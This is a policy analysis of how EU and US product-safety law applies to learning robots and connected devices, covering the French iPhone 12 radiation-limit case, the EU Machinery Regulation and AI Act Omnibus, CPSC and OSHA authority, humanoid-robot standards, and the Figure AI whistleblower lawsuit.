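European authorities can already force a company to change its software when a device breaks an ordinary safety limit. An example comes from France's radio agency, the Agence nationale des fréquences (ANFR), which had 141 mobile phones tested for their specific absorption rate (SAR), the rate at which users absorb radio energy, measured in watts per kilogram of body tissue.

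For a phone in the hand or a trouser pocket, the limit is 4 W/kg. The iPhone 12 reached 5.74 W/kg, about 44% over the limit, according to ANFR's *Temporary withdrawal from the market of the iPhone 12* (2023). It met the separate limit for a phone in a jacket pocket or bag. Regulators set these limits with a wide safety margin, so the result does not mean the phone injured anyone.

On 12 September 2023 ANFR ordered Apple to stop selling the model in France and to fix or recall the phones already in use. Officers went to shops to check that they had stopped selling it.

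The order followed more than a year of argument about how to test the phone. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsbeslutning (EU) 2025/1760* (2025), a page on a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, reproduces the Commission's account of the dispute. The phone's Body Detect function lowers transmission power when it senses movement, on the assumption that someone is holding or carrying the phone. In July 2022 a laboratory measured 5.615 W/kg with the phone clamped still. Apple objected that the clamp might have prevented Body Detect from working. ANFR replied that Apple had not mentioned the motion sensor or the algorithm in its technical file.

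Apple then proposed a test in which its own motorised device would shake the phone 1 mm from the artificial body that absorbs the energy. ANFR refused because exposure is likely to be highest at direct contact and the shaking might not resemble real use. The two sides agreed on a test at 0 mm, in which a technician would press the volume button every 20 seconds to trigger Body Detect. That test produced the figure of 5.74 in August 2023.

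Apple had refused to offer a software fix, according to ANFR, but after the order it released an update that kept the phone permanently in its low-power state. New measurements showed that the update worked. ANFR lifted the ban in mainland France on 26 October (ANFR, *IPhone 12 marketing can resume in mainland France*, 2023) and in the overseas departments on 15 December (ANFR, *IPhone 12 marketing can resume in France*, 2023).

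The correction worked only on French mobile networks. Apple maintained that the phone had always been compliant and left its behaviour elsewhere in the EU unchanged. Ireland's regulator objected to the French measure, relying on Apple's documents and test reports without testing the phone itself. That objection required the European Commission to judge the dispute, and in August 2025 its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1760* (2025) declared the French order justified. Apple still disagrees but has extended the update to the whole EU, according to its *Understanding iPhone 12 and SAR testing*.

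ANFR got the software changed about six weeks after its order without needing to read the code. It measured what the phone did, compared the result with a limit and left Apple to find a fix. This method is promising for neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The Commission also rejected Apple's proprietary test tools, partly because Apple had not disclosed the algorithm behind them. The same reasoning would help an authority that had to test a robot with its maker's private simulator.

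But ANFR was enforcing a numerical limit. An inspector could measure how hard a humanoid robot grips, but there is no comparable figure for how reliably it notices a toddler behind it. The phone's result also depended on whether the laboratory had triggered one motion sensor properly, and the two sides took a year to settle that question. A robot's learned control program may respond to thousands of details in a room, any of which could make a test unrepresentative.

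The directive also lets national authorities act against a device that meets all its requirements but still presents a risk. This could be valuable for robots, since standards will not cover every dangerous behaviour. However, the authority would have to show that the robot presents a risk, which requires people who can test such a machine.

### What changes under the Cyber Resilience Act

The security duties under the radio directive will last less than two and a half years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals them from 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. The Act includes all three duties, so keeping both sets of rules would have made companies meet overlapping requirements. Authorities can still enforce the old duties for devices placed on the market between 1 August 2025 and 10 December 2027.

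The Act applies to products with digital elements whether or not they contain a radio. A factory robot that connects only by cable is outside the scope of the radio directive but will generally be covered by the Act.

The Act also adds duties that continue after sale. A manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless the product is likely to be used for less time. The period should be longer for products likely to stay in use longer. This support requirement addresses the weakness behind the Volt Typhoon attacks. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must also supply security updates separately from updates that add functions, so the owner of a humanoid robot could install a security patch without changing how the robot walks.

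The Act's reporting duty starts earlier, on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents, and the duty extends to products sold before December 2027.

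Under these rules, the maker would have to report an intruder taking control of a fleet of robots, but not robots dropping pans because of a badly trained update, although consumer safety law might require a separate report for that. The Act's security requirements protect programs and commands against unauthorised changes. They do not cover how often an authorised program makes mistakes, how it behaves in unfamiliar rooms, or whether retraining has made it worse at avoiding people.

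### How much checking to expect

The duties will have little effect if nobody checks compliance, and national authorities differ widely in what they can do. In the iPhone case, ANFR and its Irish counterpart were enforcing the same directive, but ANFR used an accredited laboratory as well as its own, while the Irish authority relied on Apple's file.

The EU's low overall inspection rate is not encouraging either. The spring 2025 marketplace sweep came before the security duties applied, so it cannot show how many connected devices break them. An inspector can quickly see whether a device works without a password, but finding a flaw in how it authenticates updates may take a specialist weeks.

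Some authorities have started with lenient enforcement. The UK government's *Regulation (EU) 2022/30 factsheet* describes an initial focus on advising and supporting businesses, with discretion while they adapt. This approach is reasonable for small companies that intend to comply, but it does little to deter those that don't.

Member states must report by 12 December 2027 on how they have enforced the radio directive. The security duties end one day earlier, so better evidence may come too late to improve these rules. The directive leaves penalties to national law, so the same violation may cost a company more in one country than in another.

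### Security requirements or exclusion by origin

European security requirements are the same for a robot from Hangzhou, Ohio or Stockholm, whereas the American ban sets no such requirements. A member state may not block a compliant robot for reasons the directive already covers.

The European approach is a better fit for the flaws cited in the American determination. The flaw in DJI's robot vacuums was a failure of access control, which EN 18031 addresses. But when the flaw came to light in early 2026, any vacuums that DJI had placed on the EU market since August 2025 were already subject to the new duties, so a legal requirement does not guarantee a secure product.

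The American approach works better when the manufacturer itself is the threat. A device that follows EN 18031 checks whether an update comes from its manufacturer. If a hostile government forces the manufacturer to send a harmful update, the signature will be genuine and the robot will install it. But the American robot entry would stop such a manufacturer only if it built its robots abroad or used too many foreign parts.

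## European machinery law and robots that learn

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive and set rules for machines that learn. It covers most powered machines with moving parts, including those that are complete except for the software needed for their intended job. Its main purpose is to prevent machines such as robots from harming people, whereas the EU's cybersecurity rules protect them against intruders.

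The Regulation may not protect people at home. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment already covers them, and the European Union gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. A robot vacuum clearly fits that description. The 30 kg household humanoid might too, since it does chores and has Wi-Fi. In that case, its movements would fall under consumer safety law and the radio directive's general health and safety requirement, and the Regulation's clauses on learning would not apply. The exclusion would not cover the same robot if the maker sold it to restaurants, so the examples below put it in a restaurant kitchen.

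### Limits on what a machine may learn

Most of the rules on learning are in the Regulation's clause on control systems. The maker must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. After that, neither an operator nor the machine may change a setting or rule in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The kitchen robot could learn to stack plates faster, but not by letting people come closer before it stops.

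Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and some autonomy must meet further conditions:

- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions and keep the data for a year.

The limit to a defined task suits a welding arm in a cage better than a humanoid, which customers buy partly for jobs that its maker did not list. A maker could define the task as "kitchen work", which would satisfy the wording but rule out very little.

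The records should help after an accident, but access to them is limited. National authorities can request them only to check that the machine complies, so the clause gives an injured cook no right to see them. The machine must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

Authorities can also ask for source code if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand. This definition covers the program that runs a neural network, but not the millions of weights that determine what the network does. To get the weights, an authority would probably have to use its broader power to demand the information needed to demonstrate compliance.

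All these requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the maker must come as close to it as possible. This exception could excuse many shortcomings in a neural network, since no known method rules out every dangerous error.

### Contact with people

Machinery law traditionally relied on guards to keep people away from moving parts. The new Regulation also requires protection suited to machines that share a space with people or interact with them, and it covers psychological stress as well as injury. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must respond to people appropriately, for example through words or gestures, and tell operators what it is going to do and why.

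Explaining why a neural network produced a particular action is difficult. A language model could give the robot a fluent explanation, but the output of the network that moves the arms may have been based on different factors, and no clause requires anyone to check that the explanation is accurate.

The simpler rule that a machine must not drop what it is holding matters more for a robot carrying boiling water. The Regulation sets no limit on how often a robot may drop a pan. The maker decides that in its risk assessment, with help from standards where they exist.

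### When an update counts as a new machine

The Regulation defines substantial modification more narrowly than the Commission's general guide does. A physical or digital change counts only if it is unplanned, adds to the danger, and calls for certain protective measures. The measures that qualify are guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, and steps to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

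An update that lets a robot carry boiling water creates a scalding hazard. If the robot then needs a sensor that stops it when a lid slips, and the maker has to modify the safety control system to use that sensor, the update counts as a substantial modification unless the maker had planned it. If walking more slowly is enough protection, the update does not count. The maker initially makes this judgment itself, and it has a financial reason to decide that the update does not count.

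The Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes the manufacturer foresaw or planned, but it does not state when the manufacturer must have done so. Because a company always plans the updates it sends, it could argue that none of them ever count as substantial modifications. The recitals partly address this problem by expecting the original risk assessment to cover software updates foreseen at the time of sale.

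The definition covers machines already in use, so a restaurant chain would take on a manufacturer's duties if it retrained its robots to work over open fryers and had to alter their safety controls to do so. A private person who modified a robot for personal use would not take on those duties.

### Two versions of one robot

Annex I of the Regulation lists the products that may need third-party assessment. A notified body must always assess products in the six categories of Part A. Four of these cover conventional products, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-powered tools. The other two cover systems with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", whether sold separately or built into a machine. Part B has 19 categories, including chainsaws and presses, whose makers may assess their own products if they fully follow the specific harmonised standards.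 Makers of all other products do their own assessment, even if no standard exists. Neither part lists robots as a separate category.

A safety function carries out a protective measure, so its failure could increase a risk. It matters which part of the robot performs this function. Suppose the maker sells the kitchen robot in two versions, and the same neural network moves the arms in both. In the camera version, another neural network recognises people in camera images and stops the arms when someone comes too close. In the scanner version, a laser scanner and a conventional safety controller with fixed rules do this job, and the maker buys both parts from a supplier.

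| | Camera version | Scanner version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What stops the arms | Neural network | Laser scanner and conventional controller |
| Place in Annex I | Part A, for the camera system only | Scanner and controller in Part B; robot not listed |
| Who checks the stopping system | Notified body | Supplier if it follows the specific standards, otherwise a notified body |
| Who checks the network that moves the arms | Robot maker | Robot maker |
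| Safety decisions on record | When and why the camera system stopped the arms | When the controller stopped the arms, if it runs on software |

In either version, no outsider has to examine the program that moves the arms. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), the outside assessment covers only the embedded learned system, not the complete machine. If the robot also uses a neural network to keep its balance, the maker would probably call that ordinary operation rather than a safety function, although a 30 kg machine that falls on someone is plainly a hazard.

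The difference in treatment still makes some sense, because an engineer can test the scanner thoroughly. If a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second and the arms take half a second to stop, the scanner must react when the person is at least 0.8 metres away. The camera network has to react at the same distance, but it must also recognise a cook who is crouching or standing in steam. Exempting the scanner version from an outside check encourages makers to use a simple, predictable device to trigger the stop, which is good engineering.

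But the scanner protects people only from dangers it can detect. It cannot detect that the robot is about to put a hot pan on the edge of a shelf or leave a cloth on a burner. It also stops the arms whenever a cook comes close enough to take a pan. A robot that hands things to people, or helps a patient out of bed, needs some other way to judge whether contact is safe. Makers of those robots will be tempted to rely on learned safety functions.

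Even the camera version might avoid a notified body, because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also the far more common systems that learn during training and then stay fixed. The narrow reading fits the word's ordinary meaning, and the European Union says in the recitals that the outside check should not apply to software "incapable of learning or evolving". But it also justifies the check there by citing opacity and dependence on data, which a fixed network shares. The broad reading would serve the law's purpose better, since a fixed network that fails to detect a person is as dangerous as one that developed the same fault after sale.

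Industry groups listed this uncertainty among their main concerns in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025). They asked the Commission to wait at least 24 months after its application guide settles the meaning before requiring the outside check. The EU's 2026 amendments kept the January 2027 date.

The Commission could close part of the gap without a new law. It can add categories to Annex I after consulting experts, and may put a product in Part A if the product presents a serious risk and existing risk assessment methods are uncertain for the technology. Humanoids that work among people seem to fit that description. Listing them in Part A would require a notified body to assess the whole robot, including the network that moves its arms.

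### How the AI Act attaches to product law

The AI Act's route for regulated products classifies an AI system as "high-risk" if it is a safety component of such a product, or is itself the product, and if product law requires an outside assessment. The camera network would qualify, assuming it counts as self-evolving. The scanner version would contain no high-risk AI of this kind, because the robot as a whole needs no outside assessment.

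The AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. If a product law is listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I, the maker must follow both that law and the AI Act directly. If it is listed in Section B, which includes the laws on cars and aircraft, very little of the AI Act applies directly, and the EU is supposed to build similar requirements into the product law.

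The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026. The Commission must now add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

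| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including the outside check on learned safety functions |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for listed high-risk uses such as hiring, postponed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for AI in Section A products, postponed from August 2027 |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation |

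For up to 18 months, notified bodies will assess the camera network only against the Machinery Regulation's existing clauses, which do not specifically regulate training data.

The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks, so a feature meant purely for convenience does not. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, which describes the network that moves the arms. Read literally, the definition could make this network high-risk in the camera version, where the robot needs an outside assessment, but not in the scanner version, even though the network is identical. The maker could argue that the outside assessment concerns only the camera system. The delegated acts would be a good place to settle this.

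### One set of rules or weaker ones

Machine makers wanted a single set of rules. DIGITALEUROPE, the European technology industry association, argued in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that AI requirements for regulated products should come through each sector's own law. It asked for this in both machinery and radio equipment, but the Omnibus made this change only for machinery. The case is strongest for small firms. About 98% of machinery companies are small or medium-sized, and few can afford specialists in two overlapping laws.

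However, the overlap was smaller than some of the complaints implied. The AI Act already allowed makers to combine its risk and quality procedures with those they had for other laws. Before the Omnibus, the notified bodies' guidance said that a machinery body could check the AI Act's requirements without becoming a full notified body under that Act. Makers would still have had to interpret two sets of legal requirements, but they might have needed only one body to check both.

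The Commission's original proposal did not amend the Machinery Regulation. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the amendment was presented at short notice and long remained contentious. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) reports that Germany, Siemens and the chip-equipment maker ASML lobbied intensively for it, and that Chancellor Friedrich Merz pushed for it personally. Parliament approved the whole Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

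*AI Omnibus deal*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, urged lawmakers to reject the package as a rollback of safeguards, and objected that it pushes AI in machinery away from the AI Act and towards sector rules. This shift could remove some protection. The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, and it allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of its high-risk rules. The Machinery Regulation leaves penalties to each member state.

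The loss is limited. If a robot's camera network often fails to recognise wheelchair users, that is a safety problem as well as discrimination, so machinery law can deal with it. If an employer uses the robot's cameras to rate its workers, the AI Act still applies directly, because it lists monitoring workers as a high-risk use whatever product the AI is in.

Timing is a more serious worry. The AI Act's own requirements no longer apply to machinery, so if the Commission misses the August 2028 deadline for its delegated acts, nothing will replace those requirements. Parliament or the Council can also block a delegated act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that works on occupational risks, says that lawmakers meant to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. That assessment is fair.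 If the acts transferred the requirements faithfully, workers would lose little protection, and people who understand machines would be responsible for the AI requirements.

### Whether product safety is a good model for AI

Some legal scholars object to the whole approach, for reasons that apply beyond machinery. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), argued that standards bodies would do the real rule-making. The law requires "appropriate" accuracy or oversight, and committees at CEN and CENELEC, the private European standards organisations, work out what that means. Companies can pay experts to sit on these committees for years, while unions and civil society groups have less money and little formal power.

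If the kitchen robot's camera network stops it for every shadow, the robot is useless, but if the network is less sensitive, it will sometimes miss a person. Somebody has to decide how many misses are acceptable and how much work a restaurant should lose to avoid one. Engineers can measure this trade-off, but they aren't trained to decide which balance is right.

In *The EU AI Act* (2025), Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit criticise the Act for trying to protect fundamental rights with product-safety tools. An engineer can test before sale whether a machine crushes a finger, but not whether an intrusion on someone's privacy is justified, because that depends on who is doing it and why.

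A related objection is that many of AI's harms arise without a defect in any single unit. Suppose thousands of employers buy the same hiring program, and it slightly undervalues people with gaps in their careers. Each copy works as designed, and one rejection may do little harm. But an applicant whom every employer rejects for the same reason may be out of work for years. Because product law focuses on defects in the program, it can easily miss harm that comes from so many employers using it.

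Defenders of the product approach reply that standards have always contained value judgments, including how much force a machine may apply to a worker's hand, and that public authorities keep some control over them. The Commission can attach restrictions when it accepts a standard, as it did with EN 18031, or write common specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. Defenders add that an AI regulator with its own licensing system would also have to choose an acceptable number of misses, and would probably consult many of the same experts.

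Product law can also address more than injuries. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce psychological stress and to avoid designs in which the machine sets the pace of work. These requirements concern power in the workplace as much as safety. When harm depends on how people use a product, other laws can govern the user, as data protection and employment law already do.

These replies are convincing for robots but much less so for hiring or policing software. Robots mostly harm people by hitting, burning or falling on them, and investigators can usually trace the injury to a machine. The objection about standards bodies still applies to robots, but a public authority could address much of it by setting the acceptable miss rate openly and leaving the test method to engineers.

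### How ready the standards and notified bodies are

Under the old Directive, manufacturers could rely on more than 750 harmonised standards, according to NSAI, Ireland's national standards body. The EU has to list them again under the new Regulation. The law gave everyone 42 months to prepare, but the Commission did not formally ask CEN and CENELEC for standards until 20 January 2025, according to the testing company Intertek (2026). That left two years before the Regulation applies. European standards take six years on average, so a new one started that day would be finished in 2031, although revisions of existing standards should be quicker.

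Standards for the Machinery Regulation's new subjects, such as cybersecurity and AI, are furthest behind. In January, the *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), published by the European machine tool association CECIMO, said that standards for protecting control systems and logging software changes were not expected until late 2026. In August, EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Regulation. Until they are, makers may use AI Act standards that the EU has formally recognised. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises companies in the meantime to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of science.

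The Commission's October 2026 proposal to speed up standard-setting would let makers use interim results to support their claims of compliance, the Brussels Times reports. It would also open the work to other standards organisations. Interim results might help robot makers sooner than a finished standard would, but the proposal would give still more influence to bodies that work out of public view unless consumer and worker groups get a real role in them.

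Certifiers have begun to qualify as notified bodies under the Regulation. TÜV SÜD announced that it was the first, and Machinery Market's *TÜV Rheinland officially recognised by EU as ‘Notified Body’* (2025) reported that TÜV Rheinland had followed by April 2025. Both have long experience with machines, but knowing how to assess a press or a vehicle lift does not necessarily mean knowing how to test a neural network. The notified bodies' shared guidance in May 2026 contained seven sheets on technical or procedural questions, including two on learned safety systems, but neither of those two explained how to test such a system.

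An EU-type examination certificate is valid for up to five years. If the maker of the camera version updated its network every month, it would make about 60 updates in five years. The maker normally has to tell the notified body about changes that may affect compliance, but without an agreed test, the two will have to work out which updates qualify.

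## Safety standards for humanoid robots in American homes and workplaces

Americans can buy a household humanoid whose movements nobody outside the company has examined. Federal law leaves the robot's physical safety largely to the maker until after the sale, when the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can act if the robot proves dangerous. Workplaces have more rules, but most apply to the employer who uses the robot, not the company that built it.

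### When the CPSC can set a mandatory rule

Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972. Its authority depends on consumer use, so it covers home humanoids, including leased ones, whether or not they contain a radio and wherever they were made. It would not cover a robot sold only to factories. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2018 legal analysis, *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, the agency oversees about 10,000 types of product.

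The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) does not license products. A maker must test and certify a product only if a CPSC rule, ban or standard covers it, and none of these covers how a humanoid moves. If a rule covers a children's product, an accredited outside laboratory must test it. A toy robot for six-year-olds may therefore need an independent test that a 30 kg humanoid working beside the same children does not.

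The agency could write a rule for humanoids, but it would first have to show that:

- the rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury;
- voluntary standards would not reduce the risk enough, or most makers would not follow them;
- the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs;
- no less burdensome requirement would do the job.

Congress required the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to defer to voluntary standards in 1981. By 2018 the CPSC had issued only about 40 safety rules and bans under its main statute, most of them before that change. It can ban a product only if no feasible standard would protect the public.

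A CPSC standard would suit a learned control program fairly well. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a standard consists of performance requirements, warnings or instructions. The agency could therefore limit how hard a robot may strike a person, or how often it may fall on a test course, without having to understand the neural network that controls it. But the agency would need injury data and a repeatable test to justify the limit, and a new product has little injury data and few established tests.

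An unfinished voluntary standard does not stop the CPSC from acting. The statute, as published on GovInfo, lets the agency drop a rulemaking in favour of a voluntary standard only after the organisation writing the standard has given it final approval. Robot makers therefore have a reason to finish a standard for home humanoids. They will avoid a federal rule if the standard is good and they follow it, and even if it is weak, the CPSC will have to prove that before it can write a better one.

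### How a recall would work

Manufacturers, importers and sellers must tell the CPSC immediately when they have information reasonably suggesting that a product has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury. CPSC staff then grade the hazard by how likely and how severe the injuries are, and negotiate a repair, replacement or refund. A company can skip the grading through the Fast Track programme if it starts a voluntary recall almost immediately.

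If a company refuses a recall, the CPSC generally has to hold a hearing before it can order one, and the company can then challenge the order in court. The agency can ask a judge to stop sales in the meantime. The CPSC rarely goes this far, because negotiation is faster. In the 2024 fiscal year it negotiated 333 recalls covering 41 million products, according to a letter to the Senate from the National Consumers League (2026), an advocacy group.

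Recalls could work better for robots than for most goods. A maker could repair every connected humanoid overnight with a software update, while a kettle recall depends on owners seeing a notice. Confirming that the repair worked would be harder, because the CPSC has no limit or agreed test for a robot's behaviour, whereas France's radio agency had both for the iPhone 12.

Owners may also learn of a problem late. The agency must normally give a maker 15 days' notice before releasing information that identifies the company. It generally cannot publish a company's own hazard report unless the company agrees, the agency has started a case or accepted a settlement, or it finds that public safety requires disclosure. Consumer complaints usually appear in its public database within about three weeks.

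### A smaller agency under presidential control

In May 2025 President Trump fired the CPSC's three Democratic commissioners, who had recently voted to publish a proposed standard for lithium-ion batteries in e-bikes and e-scooters. The law firm Covington's *The CPSC Under Presidential Control* (2026) reports that all five commissioners supported the substance of the proposal. The two remaining Republicans nevertheless withdrew it from public comment and sent it to the White House for review. The review delayed the proposal for most of a year and led to no substantive changes.

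One of the two commissioners, Douglas Dziak, resigned in August 2025. That left the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, to run the agency alone through powers the commission had delegated, as Keller and Heckman's *And Then There Was One* describes. Staff could still negotiate recalls, but Covington thought it very doubtful that a single commissioner could adopt rules or decide contested cases.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The CPSC's statute protects its commissioners in similar terms, so they have probably lost their protection too. Feldman welcomed the decision in CPSC's *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman Regarding the Supreme Court's Decision* (2026), arguing that officials who exercise executive power should answer to the president. That is a respectable constitutional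 position, but it also means the president can fire a commissioner for voting for a robot rule the White House opposes.

The Senate confirmed two new commissioners on 7 August by 51 votes to 47, according to Product Law Perspective (2026), and the commission regained its quorum on 8 September. With only three members, it could lose the quorum again six months after any one of them leaves.

Covington points out that industry has little reason to press for a working CPSC, because companies do not need its permission to sell anything. Electronics makers would quickly complain if the FCC stopped issuing authorizations, whereas a robot maker loses nothing when the CPSC cannot write rules and may benefit.

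The administration has also sought to shrink the agency and move it into the Department of Health and Human Services. Consumer Reports' *CPSC Budget Request Would Eliminate Agency, Jeopardize Public Safety* describes a proposal to cut the agency's staff from 534 to 459 and its budget from $151 million to $135 million. The 2027 fiscal year request kept both lower figures, according to Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026). The agency says its enforcement results under Trump are the best it has had, which may be true of recalls and import seizures. A standard for humanoids, however, would need engineers, years of work and commissioners willing to defend it.

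### Workplace law binds the employer

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers, so it can act against a warehouse that uses a humanoid carelessly but cannot recall the robot. It has no specific standard for robots, according to its *Robotics* page, so it applies general rules, such as those on machine guards and cutting off energy during repairs. Where none of these rules fits, it can use the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

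An OSHA official quoted in Control Design's *Educating OSHA compliance officers on robot safety* says an inspector can cite an employer only if a rule or the general duty clause applies, the employer has violated it, there is a hazard, and workers are exposed to that hazard. Voluntary standards help show that an industry recognises a hazard. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* explains that OSHA's technical manual, which has a chapter on industrial robots, can also support a citation although it is not a rule. An employer that ignores a published robot standard therefore takes a legal risk.

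Electrical safety is the main exception to this pattern of checking afterwards. Federal rules generally require employers to use electrical equipment certified by a nationally recognised testing laboratory. OSHA recognises these private laboratories, which include UL and the American arms of TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland. They check for hazards including shock and fire. Because the duty falls on employers, federal law does not guarantee that the same robot is certified when a family buys it.

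A home can also be a workplace, but OSHA does not always regulate it as one. A cleaning company that sends someone to a house with a humanoid robot owes that worker a safe workplace, but federal rules exempt a family that hires the cleaner directly.

### What the robot standards test

The standards that bear on humanoids come from different industries, and none is specific to a balancing robot in a home.

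| Standard | Robots covered | Setting | Main concerns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 10218:2025, with a US version called ANSI/A3 R15.06 | Industrial robots, and the applications and work cells built around them | Factories | Stopping, guarding, reliable safety controls, contact with workers |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots and fleets | Factories and warehouses | Collisions, arms on moving bases, safe operation by the user |
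| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, including mobile servants | Homes and public places | Contact with people, instability, batteries, wrong autonomous decisions |
| UL 3300 | Service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots | Homes and businesses | Shock, fire, moving parts, stability |
| ISO 25785-1, still a draft | Robots that balance actively, on legs, wheels or otherwise | Industrial sites | Safety of robots that must keep moving to stay upright |

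ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, published both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025, according to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*. One part covers the robot and the other its installation. This division makes sense in a factory, because an engineer plans the layout and the same arm can be harmless in a cage but dangerous beside a walkway. At home, the buyer installs the robot, and the layout changes with everyday activity, such as when someone leaves a toy on the stairs.

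ISO 13482 is the best fit for a household humanoid on paper. It explicitly calls on designers to address hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions, which is unusual for a standard first published in 2014, but it leaves this largely to the maker's risk assessment. Two competent companies could assess the same neural network and reach different conclusions about whether it is safe enough near a sleeping baby. Under UL 3300, laboratories test more conventional things, such as batteries and moving parts. Passing is good evidence that the robot is unlikely to cause a fire, but much weaker evidence that it will recognise a child under a blanket.

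ISO's committee is writing ISO 25785-1 because the older approach does not suit machines that fall over when they stop working. ISO reported that the standard had reached the committee-draft stage, and more drafting and voting normally follow before publication. The standard covers only industrial environments, which a companion draft for other industrial mobile robots defines as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access.

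The draft also excludes inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids, according to *prEN ISO 25785-1*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. A pan of boiling water might well count as one, so a maker could follow the finished standard in full and still have no agreed test for a humanoid that cooks.

### Why an emergency stop can make a humanoid fall

Pressing the emergency stop on a conventional robot arm cuts power to the motors, and brakes hold the joints in place. Machinery standards also allow a controlled stop, in which the machine comes to rest before losing power. For an arm bolted to the floor, either method ends in a safe state.

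A two-legged humanoid stays upright only because its motors correct its balance many times a second, so it loses its balance if the power fails. A 30 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.8 metres above the floor can release up to 235 joules in a fall (30 × 9.8 × 0.8), about as much as a 5 kg bowling ball dropped from nearly 5 metres. If the robot is 1.6 metres tall and topples stiffly, like an evenly weighted pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. If its joints went limp, it would crumple and land more slowly, but it would still land on anyone beneath it. Brakes that lock the joints would make a stiff fall more likely.

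The robot could instead put down what it is holding, sit or kneel, and then switch off. This takes a second or more, during which the robot keeps moving and may push against the person who pressed the button. It also relies on the same sensors, motors and balance software that may have caused the emergency. Engineers normally want a safety function to be independent of the system it protects against, but here that is only partly possible.

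Designers can reduce the danger of a humanoid robot falling on someone by making it lighter, padding it, lowering its centre of mass or putting it on a broad wheeled base. Factories and warehouses can also keep people away from the robot, which a family can't do in its kitchen. Agility Robotics' Digit, a two-legged robot that moves containers in American warehouses, has worked in areas separated from staff.

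OSHA says many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing and setup, when workers come within the machine's reach. Its rules on hazardous energy require employers to isolate a machine's power before servicing it. With a humanoid, someone must support the robot first, because it falls when the power is cut.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

The most detailed public allegations about a humanoid's strength come from Robert Gruendel, former principal robotic safety engineer at Figure AI, a California company that wants to put robots in homes. He sued for wrongful termination in federal court on 21 November 2025. Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot could fracture*, reports his claim that he had warned executives the robots could fracture a human skull.

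Gruendel alleges that impact tests on the Figure 02 model produced more than double the force needed to break an adult's skull, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). He also says a malfunctioning robot gashed a stainless-steel refrigerator door, though reports of the gash's depth range from a quarter to three-quarters of an inch. By his account, Figure fired him in September, days after his most direct written complaints. Investors had just valued the company at $39 billion.

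Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false, according to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. Kalil also notes that Gruendel had praised the safety of Figure's batteries in June 2025. That does not contradict his complaint, since a robot with safe batteries can still have a dangerous arm.

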